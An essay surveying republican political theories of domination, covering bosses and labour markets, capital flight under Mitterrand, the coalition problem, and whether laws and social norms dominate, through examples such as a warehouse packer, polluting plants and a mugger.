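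Gourevitch's *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013) uses this history to argue that present-day neorepublicans lack an adequate conception of structural domination. Gourevitch thinks Pettit counts too few dominators. A Roman slave belonged to one man, but other citizens caught runaways and defended the laws that made slavery possible, so in Gourevitch's view the slave had "many masters". The packer is in a similar position, since she can leave any particular employer but not employers in general. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (Bryan, 2022) explains that this view requires a looser idea of what a dominator must intend. A factory owner in another state has never heard of the packer and has no plans for her, but Gourevitch still counts him as one of her dominators because he is willing to defend a distribution of property that leaves her no reasonable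 alternative to working for some owner.

Gourevitch doesn't say what makes an alternative reasonable, so Bryan turns to the philosopher G. A. Cohen. For Cohen, an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than what the person is doing and particularly bad in itself. Begging is not an acceptable alternative to packing boxes, but running a small shop might be. Bryan doubts, however, that acceptable alternatives are enough for freedom. A programmer who works for herself may still depend on Apple or Google to list her app, on terms she doesn't control. Bryan therefore identifies structural domination with depending on other people's cooperation or permission to make a living, when nothing forces them to take one's interests into account. Such dependence matters to the packer, but structural domination in this sense no longer requires anyone with a power to interfere, so a neorepublican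 could accept everything Bryan says about dependence and still deny that it is domination.

*Up Close and Personal* accounts for the distant factory owner more simply, by treating the distribution of property as a cause of personal domination. By defending property law, the owner helps cause the packer's subjection to her boss, but he does not thereby dominate her himself. If supporting the system were enough to make someone a dominator, it would be hard to count only owners, because a think-tank employee who writes in praise of free markets and a fellow packer who believes in private property support it too. On the paper's account, anyone who opposes the domination has a reason to change the distribution of property, without having to count more people as dominators.

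People left off that list can still be to blame. The paper compares two men under nineteenth-century British marriage law, which gave husbands almost unchecked power over their wives. One is a bachelor who loudly defends the law, and the other is a husband who campaigns against it and refuses to use the powers it gives him. Only the husband dominates a wife, but the bachelor seems more to blame.

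This reply is persuasive while the packer has a boss, but less so when she is between jobs. No firm can then dismiss her or assign her shifts, although she will have to put herself under some firm's power within weeks. In Pettit's terms, it is only possible *that* someone will come to dominate her, and he treats such a possibility as a risk. "Risk" seems an odd word for something she can hardly avoid.

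Pettit suggests an answer in his 2026 paper. He writes that a complaint of injustice always needs someone to address, but that this can be a bystander who could put things right, rather than an offender. His example is people whose hard-earned skills become useless because of a new technology. Nobody set out to harm them, but they can complain to the state if it leaves them so poor that they have to accept a contract under which someone will dominate them. The jobless packer can make the same complaint without claiming that every owner in the country is already her master.

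Owners could still become a single master if they worked together. If the local warehouse owners agreed not to hire anyone whom another had dismissed, they would have a shared plan and could together shut the packer out of her trade, which none of them could do alone. Something like this happened around Thibodaux, where the planters had the support of the governor and the militia. Most owners in an ordinary labour market have no such plan.

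### When competition leaves the boss no choice

The opposite objection is that Pettit counts too many dominators, because a boss in a competitive market only does what competition requires. The political theorist Michael Thompson makes this argument about a factory owner who could dismiss the whole workforce and move production abroad for cheaper labour. Thompson thinks economic pressure would probably force the move whoever the owner was, so the workers depend less on the owner than on the economic system. If he is right, the owner has no power to interfere at will. *Up Close and Personal* gives a clearer case of someone without that power, in which a kidnapper makes a man guard a prisoner at gunpoint. The guard is not the prisoner's master, because the prisoner's fate doesn't depend on the guard's will.

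The paper has two replies to Thompson. One is that market pressure does not force an owner to do anything. Following the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, the paper treats a choice as involuntary when every alternative would push a person's well-being below some minimum. Someone who hands his money to a highwayman has no acceptable alternative, and neither does a worker who takes a job because he would otherwise starve. An owner who settles for lower profits is much better off than either. Even an owner who went bankrupt could take a job in someone else's factory.

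That works for a human owner, but a company has no well-being to protect. The closest equivalent is its survival, and a firm that paid far more than its rivals might not survive. It could choose to pay well until it closed, but the packer would gain little.

The other reply is that even if competition dictated every economic decision, a boss could still harass workers or pressure them about politics, since neither need affect profits. Suppose, for example, that competition confines the packer's wage to between $20 and $21 an hour. If the firm paid less than $20, its packers would leave for other warehouses, and if it paid more than $21, it would lose money on each of them. Over a 40-hour week, the firm's power over her wage amounts to $40. But the firm also decides whom to dismiss, who works nights and whom to discipline for being slow.

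These decisions can cost her much more than the wage can. If she needs six weeks to find another job, dismissal costs her at least $4,800, as much as she would lose over 120 weeks by earning the lowest wage instead of the highest. If the firm spends $500 to find and train her replacement, a supervisor with a grudge can make her lose $4,800 while the firm loses $500 and he loses nothing.

Thompson could answer that competition also punishes firms that waste $500. But a firm that pays the packer $20 an hour makes up to $2,080 a year from employing her, so it can afford to lose some money on grudges. Even a firm with no money to spare still has to choose between equally profitable options. If two packers are equally fast and one of them has to work nights, the firm's profits are the same whichever one it picks, so the supervisor is free to favour the packer who shares his politics or laughs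 at his jokes. Many decisions that matter a great deal to workers make little difference to a firm's profits, so competition does little to constrain those decisions.

Now suppose she could find an equally good job in a day. Dismissal would then cost her $160. The firm would be as free to dismiss her as before, but its threat to do so would hardly matter. Competition between employers can therefore protect a worker by giving her another job to go to, but it does not take away her boss's choices, which Thompson's argument requires it to do.

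*Up Close and Personal* accepts a weaker version of Thompson's point, that owners can resist market pressure but most won't. Appeals to their consciences are therefore unlikely to change much, and predicting how firms will treat their workers requires looking at the firms' incentives. This view is compatible with the claim that firms dominate workers, since firms could still act otherwise.

### The bank that refuses a loan

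A firm might also say that it was only doing what its role required. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit accepts this kind of excuse for a bank that refuses someone a loan. He thinks the bank does not have that person under its will, provided it is only doing what banks have to do by the local standards for their role. Such a bank does not act on any preference about how the customer should behave, and Pettit says it operates "like a force of nature".

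Taken as a general rule, this would excuse almost any corporation. The warehouse could say it dismissed the packer because warehouses always dismiss people in a slow month. A slaveholder could have said he punished his slaves only as much as other slaveholders did. Republicans can't accept these excuses, because domination depends on what someone can do, however conventionally they behave. A bank that knows it could turn a customer down for her politics has power over her even if it lends by the usual standards.

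Pettit doesn't apply the excuse consistently either. In *On the People's Terms*, he worries about how a large corporation may treat a town that would be in serious economic trouble if the corporation left. But a corporation that leaves in search of cheaper labour is also doing what corporations do, so the excuse would cover it too.

A better reason for saying that the bank does not dominate its customer is that a loan is an offer, and if she can get one on similar terms from another bank, a refusal takes away nothing she had. In that case, though, the bank lacks the power to interfere, and there is no need to compare it to a force of nature. The comparison also fits badly with Pettit's view of companies as agents.

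If a regulator fined banks for refusing loans on political grounds, and customers could appeal to an independent body, the bank would have to keep to its role whether it wanted to or not. For Lovett, that would be enough to prevent domination, though Pettit would also want loan applicants to have some control over the rules. Likewise, the warehouse firm's custom of dismissing people only in slow months protects the packer only if someone can hold the firm to it.

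### The wage that nobody sets

The warehouse cannot pay the packer $30 an hour for long. If $21 is too little to live on decently, neither her supervisor nor the firm's owners can do much about it. The political theorist William Clare Roberts, in a reading of Marx, holds that market forces themselves can dominate people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Roberts's view by comparing markets with masters in two ways. A slave has to do what his master wants, whatever he himself judges worth doing. Producers in a market likewise have to make what is most profitable, whatever they think it best to make, or lose their customers to someone who does. A slave also can't contest his master's decisions. A producer can contest a rival's prices by selling something better or cheaper, but doing so only keeps the market going.

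On this view, the market dominates the boss as well as the packer. *Up Close and Personal* quotes Marx's remark that competition confronts each capitalist with "external coercive laws". But if both are dominated, it is harder to say what is distinctive about the packer's complaint. The boss can put the packer on the night shift, though neither can control the prices they face.

As Bryan points out, Pettit and Lovett treat exchange in a competitive market as a model of non-domination, because prices depend on everyone's choices and no one can set them at will. So they think the packer's wage leaves her free because nobody decides it, whereas on Roberts's reading it can still leave her unfree. The disagreement is about what was wrong with slavery. If it was dependence on someone's will, an impersonal price can't wrong the packer in the same way, but perhaps it can if the wrong was having to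 obey a power that one could not contest.

Unlike a company, the market is not an agent, so it could never decide to spare her. Someone who shares Roberts's view could reply that this objection begs the question by assuming that domination requires a will. But a market also differs from a master because people can contest its outcomes from outside it, by changing the law. If the legislature raises the minimum wage to $23, every warehouse has to pay it, and none loses business to a rival that pays $20. Warehouses may charge their customers more or hire fewer packers, so the change might not help everyone. Still, it shows that the range from $20 to $21 depended on the law as well as the market. The state could have written that law differently, and the state is an agent to which she can complain.

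### Vrousalis on owners, workers and the state

In *The Capitalist Cage* (2020), Vrousalis gives the state a role in the worker's domination without making it the worker's master. He begins with a man who finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price for pulling her out. The man dominates her, but he could as easily have found another man there, or fallen in himself. Vrousalis then adds someone who pushes only women into pits. The man at the edge still demands the price, but his power is now part of a wider pattern in which men dominate women.

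Vrousalis calls an agent, a role or an internalised norm a regulator if it helps to uphold domination in the right way. Merely helping to cause the domination isn't enough. Someone who trips over a wire and accidentally kills the leader of a feminist revolution helps patriarchy to survive, but Vrousalis doesn't count him as one of its regulators. Where owners dominate workers, the main regulator is the state, which enforces contracts and property rights.

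Vrousalis agrees with Pettit that structures themselves do not dominate. He thinks people who say they do confuse what makes domination possible with who dominates. He also rejects the idea that constraints on a boss make the boss a fellow victim. In a short summary of the article, he discusses *The Grand Illusion*, Jean Renoir's film about French prisoners and their German gaolers in the First World War. The war constrains the gaolers too, but not in the way it constrains the prisoners.

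Unlike Pettit, Vrousalis holds that owners have a collective power over workers even if they never form a group. To show how, he imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards. Prisoners can become guards by squeezing through a few loopholes, and the share of guards stays at around one per cent without anyone planning it. The guards would be worse off if the prison closed, so each has a reason to keep order. They need no joint plan, and a guard may do his part while expecting another to neglect hers. Vrousalis thinks owners similarly hold their power over workers without any shared intention.

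The prison example doesn't clearly show this. Each guard has power over the prisoners, so Pettit could count ten dominators. The case for a collective power is stronger if a prisoner whom one guard lets out will run into the other nine. But the guards must then be ready to back each other up, and Vrousalis allows that they may monitor one another and punish those who don't cooperate. Guards who do that and know they can rely on each other are close to being a team, and Pettit would count a team as an agent.

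Warehouse owners usually don't back each other up in this way. If one dismisses a good packer, the others are glad to hire her. But if she tried to start her own business in any of their warehouses, the police would remove her. The state gives the owners the backing that the guards have to give each other. Vrousalis is therefore right to give the state a central place, but if it enforces each owner's rights, there is less need to suppose that the owners also have a collective power.

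### Remedies for the packer

If the firm dominates the packer, she needs protection against it. Pettit recommends employment law, the right to strike, and welfare that keeps people from having to accept bad contracts. He has also defended a basic income, which the state would pay to everyone, working or not, and has argued that a well-functioning labour market would protect workers by letting them leave bad employers easily. Bryan describes a more market-friendly programme from the political theorist Robert Taylor, who would break up monopolies and give every citizen a grant of capital. Taylor would keep at-will employment because he thinks workers who can afford to leave don't need protection against dismissal.

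An unemployment benefit of $400 a week would cut what the packer loses in six weeks without work from $4,800 to $2,400. A basic income of the same amount would not reduce the loss, since she would receive it whether or not she worked, but it would let her eat while she looked for work. Neither would help much in a dispute over a single night shift. Gourevitch calls the threat to quit "a kind of nuclear option", too drastic to be believable in small disagreements. The defender of Pettit in *Up Close and Personal* agrees, and adds that this is a complaint about a boss's power, so it doesn't depend on there being many masters. A rule that assigned night shifts in rotation would help the packer more in such a dispute.

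If all owners are a worker's masters, a better boss or an easier exit won't free her, because she would only be moving from one master to another. She and every other worker need a share in the ownership of their workplaces. This was the programme of the Knights of Labor, and Gourevitch defends it against the view that a basic income is enough. Neorepublicans can support it too, as a way of giving workers control over decisions that bosses now make. But worker-owned warehouses would still have to compete with each other. If the market is the master, their worker-owners would still be servants, and freedom would require people to decide together much of what prices now determine.

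Vrousalis would keep the market but stop it from determining how well people live. He borrows a scheme from the political theorist Joseph Carens in which firms still try to maximise profits, but taxes then equalise incomes. People could learn from prices what was scarce without being threatened with poverty. Vrousalis imagines two bosses, Bill and Rosa, who each tell a cook to make an omelette with mushrooms and no tomatoes. The cook has to obey Bill under capitalism because he might dismiss her, whereas she follows Rosa's instruction under Carens's scheme because tomatoes are in short supply.

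The scheme depends on the large assumption that people will work hard for reasons other than money. It also wouldn't settle who works nights. Vrousalis stipulates that Rosa has only the power that the sensible use of resources requires, but if two packers are equally good at the job, resources are used equally well whichever one she puts on the night shift. She could still choose the one she dislikes, unless the packers had some say.

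## Capital flight: investors who act alike without coordinating

Owners can prevent a government from raising the packer's minimum wage or equalising incomes through taxes if they move their money abroad. They don't have to consult each other first.

Jaarte bases his case for domination without an agent on an example of capital flight. A progressive government wins an election with majority support after promising to nationalise major industries, raise corporate taxes and strengthen unions. Hundreds of investors expect their profits to fall, and each separately signals that they intend to move money to a neighbouring country. If they all did, the resulting recession would seriously harm most citizens and probably make the government lose the next election. The government therefore drops its programme and adopts one that businesses prefer.

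Jaarte compares the investors' veto to a constitutional monarch's veto, which republicans have always opposed. But a monarch can decide whether to use the veto, while nobody makes that decision for the investors as a whole.

### France under Mitterrand

Jaarte's main historical example is France, where voters elected the socialist François Mitterrand as president on 10 May 1981. According to *France's left-wing economic policy and the subsequent austerity turn*, published by the Paris economics museum Citéco, his government then nationalised banks and industrial firms, sharply raised welfare benefits, shortened the working week to 39 hours, lowered the retirement age to 60 and introduced a wealth tax.

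France belonged to the European Monetary System, which kept the franc's value close to that of the German mark. When people sold francs, the Bank of France had to buy them with its reserves of foreign currency. If the reserves ran low, the government had to devalue the franc or leave the system. It had devalued three times by March 1983. Phenomenal World's *François Mitterrand's Austerity Turn* (2021) quotes François Morin, an economist who advised the prime minister, as saying that the government could not carry out its reforms while markets could attack the currency.

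The retreat began in June 1982 with a freeze on wages and spending. *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was* (Fulla, 2023) dates the rest to a few days in March 1983. On the 21st, West Germany agreed to new exchange rates. On the 23rd, Mitterrand publicly endorsed austerity, and on the 25th his finance minister, Jacques Delors, announced ten measures to cut domestic demand by 65 billion francs. Wages no longer rose automatically with prices, taxes went up, and state-owned companies lost subsidies, though they stayed in state hands. The New Statesman quotes Mitterrand describing himself as "divided between two ambitions: constructing Europe, and social justice".

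Jaarte says that capital flight played a central role in this reversal, but it was not the only cause. Fulla argues that the change was gradual and that officials had wanted austerity from the start. The 1981 stimulus was about 1 per cent of national income, half the size of the one a right-wing government tried in 1975. Phenomenal World puts more weight on the weakness of French industry. Households spent much of their higher pay on foreign cars and appliances, which widened the trade deficit and put more pressure on the franc. West Germany also made demands, and Delors's measures were France's side of the bargain over exchange rates. France is therefore good evidence that people who move money can narrow a government's choices, but weaker evidence that they can overturn its programme by themselves.

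### Why no investor is a dominator

Jaarte imagines a case without these complications, in which 1,000 investors own equal shares of a country's capital and a recession will follow if at least 200 of them leave. No single investor can cause the recession or, if several hundred are ready to leave, prevent it. So on Pettit's definition, none of them has the power to interfere with anyone by leaving.

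The investors as a body don't have that power either. They have no procedure for reaching common judgements, so they are not a group agent as a company is, and they don't intend to do anything together. Lovett and Pettit borrow Hobbes's word "multitude" for people in this position. Their example is consumers, who jointly change the price of goods without trying to act together, although none of them can change it alone. Jaarte assumes that the investors have not formed a cartel, because he wants to show that they can dominate without one.

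Jaarte therefore proposes to widen the definition. The investors are what the philosopher Stephanie Collins calls a diffuse collective, people who behave alike without shared goals or coordination, and he argues that such a collective can dominate.

### The coalition problem

Any wider definition of domination has to specify which groups dominate. Kolodny worried that any large enough set of people could gang up on an individual. The political theorist Keith Dowding had raised the same difficulty in 2011 and called it the coalition problem. The other passengers on a bus, for example, could throw any one passenger off. If that possibility amounts to domination, there is little point in complaining about domination.

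Simpson made the problem harder for republicans by using their own treatment of the kindly slaveholder. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can overpower him, though none can alone. If one master is looking for an accomplice and the other two are kindly, the slave depends on the goodwill of those two. If all three are kindly, he is safer, but still only their goodwill protects him, and republicans say that goodwill does not make a slave free.

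Simpson's more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of the group that Indian villagers once called untouchable, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. If an angry Brahmin at the well is looking for someone to help attack him, the Dalit is at the bystanders' mercy. Now suppose everyone in the village comes to reject caste, and the Dalit pumps water without fear. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and nothing else would stop an attack. Simpson argues that, by the republicans' own standard, the villagers still dominate him. The same reasoning applies to anyone a few others could overpower, including kings and generals.

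### Group agents, teams and latent teams

List and Pettit answered that a group can dominate only if it is a group agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a professor facing a class. The students could stop the lecture if they all chose to, and they may all dislike the professor, but they have no organised way of acting on that dislike. It would be different if they had agreed to drive the professor off campus after the next surprise quiz.

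Simpson replied that republicans themselves attribute power to citizens, who are not a group agent. They say that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if the citizens can resist it, by revolution if necessary. Simpson uses "team" for people who act jointly without being a group agent, and argues that a team can have a power before it has formed. For example, suppose holidaymakers on a beach could reach a drowning swimmer by linking arms. If someone shouts "Can we save him?", the right answer is yes, even though nobody has linked arms yet. If citizens have the power to resist their government in this sense, students also have the power to chase out their professor. Simpson concludes that everyone is always under the power of either the state or the people.

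Lovett and Pettit accept that teams exist, but deny that every set of people has the powers of a team. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two of her neighbours would each like to attack her, but would need the other's help. They can't do it unless each knows what the other wants, and knows that the other knows. They also need an obvious plan, such as a place on her route to wait. Finding an accomplice is risky, because approaching the wrong neighbour would expose a would-be attacker. Until the two overcome these obstacles, they can't attack her together, though they might become able to.

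People sometimes overcome the obstacles to coordinating without discussing it. Lovett and Pettit describe a black customer who enters a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everybody there knows that if one of the white customers orders him out, the rest will back the order up. Lovett later called such people a latent team, meaning that they have already solved the problem of coordinating or are about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. Any diner who objects can count on the staff and the other diners for support, so the diners dominate him. Students don't dominate their professor, because a student who charges at the lectern can't count on anyone's support.

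The same distinction answers Simpson's point about the state. In a healthy democracy, people who protest against an abusive government can expect others to join them, but people who attack a random neighbour can't. The distinction works less well for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit say that masters who have no common understanding don't yet dominate the slave, though he may have every reason to fear that they soon will. The difference between dominating him now and doing so soon seems very small if the masters have dinner together every night.

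Investors have no coordination problem to solve, so they are not a latent team. A lynch mob may break up if its members doubt each other, but investors who expect a tax to ruin their profits have reason to leave whether or not anyone else does. If others go first and the currency starts to fall, the rest have even more reason to follow. Their lack of coordination therefore doesn't make them less dangerous, but it does mean they cannot jointly decide to spare the government, whereas the diners could decide to let the homeless man stay.

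### The fisherman and the chemical plants

Jaarte makes his case for diffuse domination with a smaller example. Alice and Andy each own a chemical plant upstream of a fisherman called Bart. Neither plant's waste does harm by itself, but together the two form a compound that kills fish. Without coordinating, each owner tells Bart that they will dump their waste in the river unless he pays the $1,000 a month it costs to dispose of it. Bart can't afford to lose his catch and has no legal remedy, so he pays one of them.

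Jaarte argues that neither owner, Alice or Andy, dominates Bart individually, because neither can make him pay them in particular. But Bart has to pay somebody, so Jaarte concludes that Alice and Andy dominate him as a diffuse collective.

With only two plants, though, Pettit might find an ordinary dominator. If Andy is going to dump his waste and Alice knows it, she alone decides whether the fish die. Jaarte says the owners could be unaware of each other. That could avoid the problem, since on Pettit's view people don't have power to interfere if they don't know about it.

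Adding a third plant solves the problem even if everyone has full information. Suppose any two of the three wastes are enough to poison the river, and all three owners mean to dump. No owner can save the fish by holding back, because the other two owners' waste would still kill the fish. Bart now has to pay two owners a total of $2,000 a month.

In general, if there are *n* plants and the waste from *k* of them is enough to poison the river, Bart has to pay *n* − *k* + 1 owners. Likewise, if the departure of 200 of the 1,000 investors would cause a recession, the government has to persuade 801 to stay. It can hardly bargain with each of them, so it changes its policy instead.

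Bart's payments also change who has power over him. Once he is paying two of the three owners $2,000 a month and the third is dumping, either of the two could kill the fish by breaking the deal. Pettit would then recognise both as dominators.

### Would it matter to Bart if the owners merged?

If Alice and Andy formed a single group agent, Jaarte argues, Pettit would have to agree that it dominated Bart. But Bart would have the same options as before, and powerful people he couldn't control would still be deciding his fate. He couldn't regard himself as a free and independent person in either case. Jaarte concludes that if republicans object to domination because it damages people's standing, they should also object to Bart's original situation, even if they prefer to call it quasi-domination.

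This argument relies on the eyeball test, which Lovett and Pettit think cannot show that there is a dominator. It also understates what a merger would change. While the owners are separate, Bart can refuse an owner who asks for $1,500, because a rival will accept $1,000. A single company could charge him as much as his catch is worth, or refuse to deal with him because of how he votes. Even if the merger left Bart's options unchanged at first, the company could do more to him later if it chose. Republicans have to take that difference seriously, since they also object to the kindly slaveholder because of what he could do.

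In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli (2026) doubts that investors harm people's status. She argues that people subject to investment markets feel powerless and detached, but have nobody to ingratiate themselves with. An ordinary worker can't charm 801 strangers the way Bart can try to charm Alice. Cordelli calls the harm they do suffer alienation, meaning that citizens can't see their society as something they have made together and would endorse. She compares them to a person who leaves life-changing decisions to a trustworthy and transparent computer. Nobody would be dominating this person, but their life would not feel like their own.

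Cordelli's description fits most citizens better than Jaarte's does. It fits their ministers less well, because ministers do try to please investors on the citizens' behalf.

### Jaarte's definition

On Jaarte's definition, a diffuse collective dominates someone if and only if its members share a behavioural propensity that constitutes uncontrolled interference with that person's basic liberties. People share a propensity if it would be rational for each, given their own aims and beliefs, to respond to the same trigger in the same way, even if some fail to do so through inattention or weakness of will. The behaviour must also fall under a category that the public recognises, such as pollution or capital flight. Otherwise the customers who keep the chemical plants in business might count as members too.

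The propensity counts as interference if the number of people who would act on it is large enough to change what someone else can rationally do. The interference is uncontrolled if its victims can't force enough members to consider the victims' interests. Jaarte adds that the power must be mostly one-sided.

He argues that capital flight meets all these conditions. If enough money leaves, some people lose their jobs, and those who keep them are in a weaker position to bargain with their employers. Tax revenue falls, so the state has less to spend on people who need benefits. Even if a recession would threaten the basic liberties of only 30 per cent of the population, few voters could be sure they would not be among them, so they have reason not to vote for the policy that would trigger it. Investors' power over people's livelihoods therefore gives them power over people's politics, as it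 did for the landlord who could tell his tenant how to vote. Most citizens have no similar threat to make against investors. The richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of the country's stock-market wealth, and workers can take their labour abroad only by moving there themselves.

The definition avoids the coalition problem because it requires a propensity that people actually have. Students with no inclination to attack their professor don't dominate anyone, whatever they might do if they felt differently.

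This solution has a serious drawback for a republican. It implies that if all the investors became convinced socialists tomorrow, their domination would end, although they would hold the same money and could change their minds again. Republicans deny that a slave becomes free when his master has a change of heart. Jaarte accepts this difference and says that he isn't offering a complete theory of unfreedom. His account still keeps part of the republican idea, since investors can dominate even citizens who don't want the reforms that capital flight rules out.

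Cordelli objects that investors don't all have the same propensities. Those who own wind farms, for example, may gain from climate policies that drive other investors away. Jaarte can reply that only the investors who would leave belong to the collective. But its membership would then change with every policy, so the dominators would be different for a tax on oil companies than for a tax on wind farms. Jaarte expects the membership to overlap considerably across policies that threaten profits in general, as higher corporate taxes or stronger unions might.

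### Investors who have no choice

Competition may force investors to leave. Jaarte imagines two firms that make the same product in different countries. The one that pays less tax can spend more on machinery and skilled workers, and eventually it drives the other out of business. Even if every investor in the high-tax country were too patriotic to move money abroad, foreign rivals would still outcompete their firms, and the government would still face a recession. So the investors' willingness to leave doesn't seem to take away any option the government would otherwise have had.

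Jaarte replies that few real markets are so competitive, and that investors who are free to leave when they must will also leave when it is merely profitable. He adds that capital flight is faster, since investors can sell their holdings very quickly, while a firm that is losing customers may survive for some time. This difference matters because a few years' delay may be all an elected government needs to show that its programme works.

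But Jaarte also thinks that investors would dominate citizens even if the same recession were certain to happen on the same day without them. He compares them to a murderer whose victim would otherwise have died at someone else's hands a second later. The murderer did kill the victim, but domination depends on whether someone has the power to take an option away, and here citizens never had the option of reform without a recession. Jaarte also makes an argument about status, that a recession caused by capital flight sends citizens the message that owners may rightfully bring down the economy unless they get their way, whereas a recession caused by competition need not. But citizens would first have to know which kind of recession they were in, and writers on France still disagree about what forced Mitterrand to change course.

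Cordelli makes much the same argument about investors as Thompson did about factory owners, and concludes that workers are subject to competition and not to the investors' whim. Jaarte holds that interference can be uncontrolled even if those who interfere have no reasonable alternative. On that view, a guard might dominate his prisoner even if a kidnapper is forcing him at gunpoint to keep watch.

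### Voters, shoppers and tourists

Philosophers say that any theory of domination should avoid "cheap domination", in which domination is so common that it stops being a serious complaint. Jaarte's requirement that power run mostly one way excludes some of the most likely examples. Voters who win an election interfere with those who lose it, but each loser had the same power as each winner. The French households that bought foreign cars in 1982 also helped to defeat Mitterrand's programme, but they weren't dominating each other, because any household could do to the others what they could do to it.

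Other cases are harder to exclude. Suppose an island relies on tourism, and its government wants to tax hotel rooms to pay for a hospital. Thousands of families in richer countries would respond by booking holidays somewhere cheaper. Everyone knows that the families share this propensity, and the islanders' livelihoods depend on it. The islanders can't make the families consider their interests and have no similar power over them. On Jaarte's definition, the families dominate the islanders.

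Pettit could say that the tourists have only turned down an offer, which isn't interference. Jaarte can't easily give the same answer, because an investor who chooses another country has also only turned down an offer. He might distinguish closing a factory from deciding not to build one, since people who already work in a factory expect it to be there next month, but the islanders also expect visitors every summer.

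So Jaarte's account implies that many people are dominators merely because they spend their money where they like, though it doesn't imply that everyone is dominated. The investors still seem worse than the tourists, because a small, very rich minority can prevent the majority from governing the country. That is a complaint about political inequality, and Jaarte notes that Vrousalis and the philosopher Thomas Christiano have criticised the state's dependence on capital on those grounds, without using the idea of non-domination.

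Unlike the coalitions that worried Dowding, capital flight is a problem governments can address. Jaarte suggests that they control the movement of capital or agree with other countries to adopt similar economic policies. Citizens can therefore complain to their state if it does neither, much as the packer could complain about the law that shaped her wage.

France had strict exchange controls under Mitterrand. *Writing the rules of global finance* (Abdelal 2006) reports that some on the French left believed the rich and well connected got their money out anyway, while everyone else faced limits on spending for foreign travel. The government began to relax the controls at the end of 1983 and removed the last of them in January 1990. A common tax rate across countries might be harder to evade, since investors would have fewer places to go, but each country in the agreement could attract their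 money by breaking it.

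## The mugger and the slaveholder: whether laws and social norms dominate

Unlike investors who move their money abroad, laws and customs do not act, but slaveholders, husbands and bosses have owed most of their power to them. Some philosophers conclude that the laws and customs themselves dominate. Pettit thinks that only the agents who get power from them do. Much of the recent argument is about an example in which a robber attacks someone in a park.

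### The mugger in the park

The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, describes a mugger who points a gun at someone walking through a park at dusk and demands their valuables. Pettit counts this as domination. While the gun is out, the walker can do only what the mugger allows, and he might shoot even if they hand over their wallet.

Gädeke thinks this verdict leads to a dilemma. Suppose the mugger could shoot any of fifty people in the park but is pointing his gun only at the walker. If the power to interfere is enough for domination, he dominates all fifty, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. That seems far too many. The philosopher Henry Richardson had objected that a kidnapper would likewise dominate everyone he might kidnap. But if the mugger dominates only the walker, it must be because he is threatening the walker, and a threat is interference.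 Republicans would then lose their reason for saying that a slaveholder dominates slaves he leaves alone.

Pettit's other conditions reduce the number of people the mugger dominates. The mugger must have his gun with him, because a gun left at home gives him only a potential power, and he must know whom he could rob. If he has noticed twenty of the fifty, he dominates twenty. Gädeke doesn't think these conditions are enough, because the mugger would still dominate a sunbather he had noticed just as he dominates the person he holds at gunpoint.

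Pettit can say that the mugger dominates both of them but interferes with only one, as a slaveholder dominates all his slaves even if he whips only one. Gädeke answers that if interference explains the difference, republicans miss what is distinctive about domination. But she also says that where law and custom let husbands do as they like, a husband who rapes his wife and one who doesn't are both dominators, and the rape is worse because of the harm it does. If she can say this, Pettit can say the same about the mugger, so the dilemma alone doesn't refute him.

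Gädeke has a better argument from what laws can achieve. Even a perfectly just republic would have some muggers. Its police and courts could make robbery rare, but they couldn't stop every potential robber. If such a robber is a dominator, then the most that good laws can do about domination is make interference unlikely, and critics since Paley have said that non-domination is nothing more than unlikely interference. In slavery or patriarchal marriage, however, laws can abolish the position that gives one group of people power over another.

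### Momentary advantages and lasting positions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination illustrates Gädeke's view with a robbery in the American South before the Civil War. A man who has just escaped from slavery meets an elderly slaveholder on the road and demands his money. For the moment, nothing prevents him from beating the old man to death. But if anyone else comes along, the slaveholder can expect help, and the escaped man can expect to go back into slavery.

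Gädeke calls power like the escaped man's "opportunistic" because it lasts only as long as circumstances favour him. A slaveholder's power is "robust" because the law upholds it even if his slave is stronger and cleverer than he is. Gädeke holds that only robust power is domination.

Social norms can also create such positions. Gädeke imagines a society in which rape is illegal, but most people think that a woman who refuses a man is only flirting, and police and courts hardly ever act on her complaint. A rapist there will get away with it even if there are witnesses, whereas in a society that treats women as equals he has to hope that nobody comes along. A school can have norms of this kind too. On Gädeke's account, a child who bullies pupils for liking *Star Wars* dominates them if the other children and the staff go along with it.

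So whether the mugger dominates anyone depends on the society around the park. Suppose eight of the twenty people he has noticed are women, and the society tolerates men who mug women but punishes men who mug men. He then dominates the eight women and none of the twelve men, though he could shoot any of the twenty. If the society punished all muggers, he would dominate nobody.

On this account, domination also depends on people who sustain the dominator's position, for whom Gädeke borrows the term "peripheral agents". They include anyone who repeats or accepts the excuse about flirting, and some of them are women. They help to give men power over women, but that doesn't make them dominators. Gädeke can therefore agree with Gourevitch that a slave's condition depends on far more people than his owner, without saying that the slave has many masters.

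Pettit still thinks the mugger dominates. In his 2026 paper, he says that someone who generally has little power can dominate by taking advantage of a passing opportunity. On that view, the escaped man briefly dominates a slaveholder whose class has dominated him all his life. Gädeke objects that this makes a white man mugging a black woman in a racist and sexist society resemble a black woman mugging a white man "in all relevant respects".

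That overstates the case against Pettit. He can point out that the white man is much less likely to go to prison, and that many other people have power over the black woman. Gädeke responds to the point about prison by asking why pepper spray wouldn't protect the mugger's victim as well as equal standing would, if what matters is how bad the consequences of interfering would be for him.

The political philosopher Andreas Schmidt extends this by imagining two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without laws. Each could kill the other at will, so on Pettit's definition each dominates the other. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, finds this hard to reconcile with the usual idea of domination as mastery or servitude, since neither gunslinger has a lower standing than the other. Pettit could accept the result, because each man is at the other's mercy. Whether that is enough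 for domination depends on whether the slave's main complaint was about power or standing, a question on which Pettit and Kolodny disagree.

Gädeke's account does avoid Kolodny's objection that domination would be everywhere. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, points out that on this account, people who could interfere with someone dominate that person only if they also have a position of power over them in the society they share.

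### People who have no particular master

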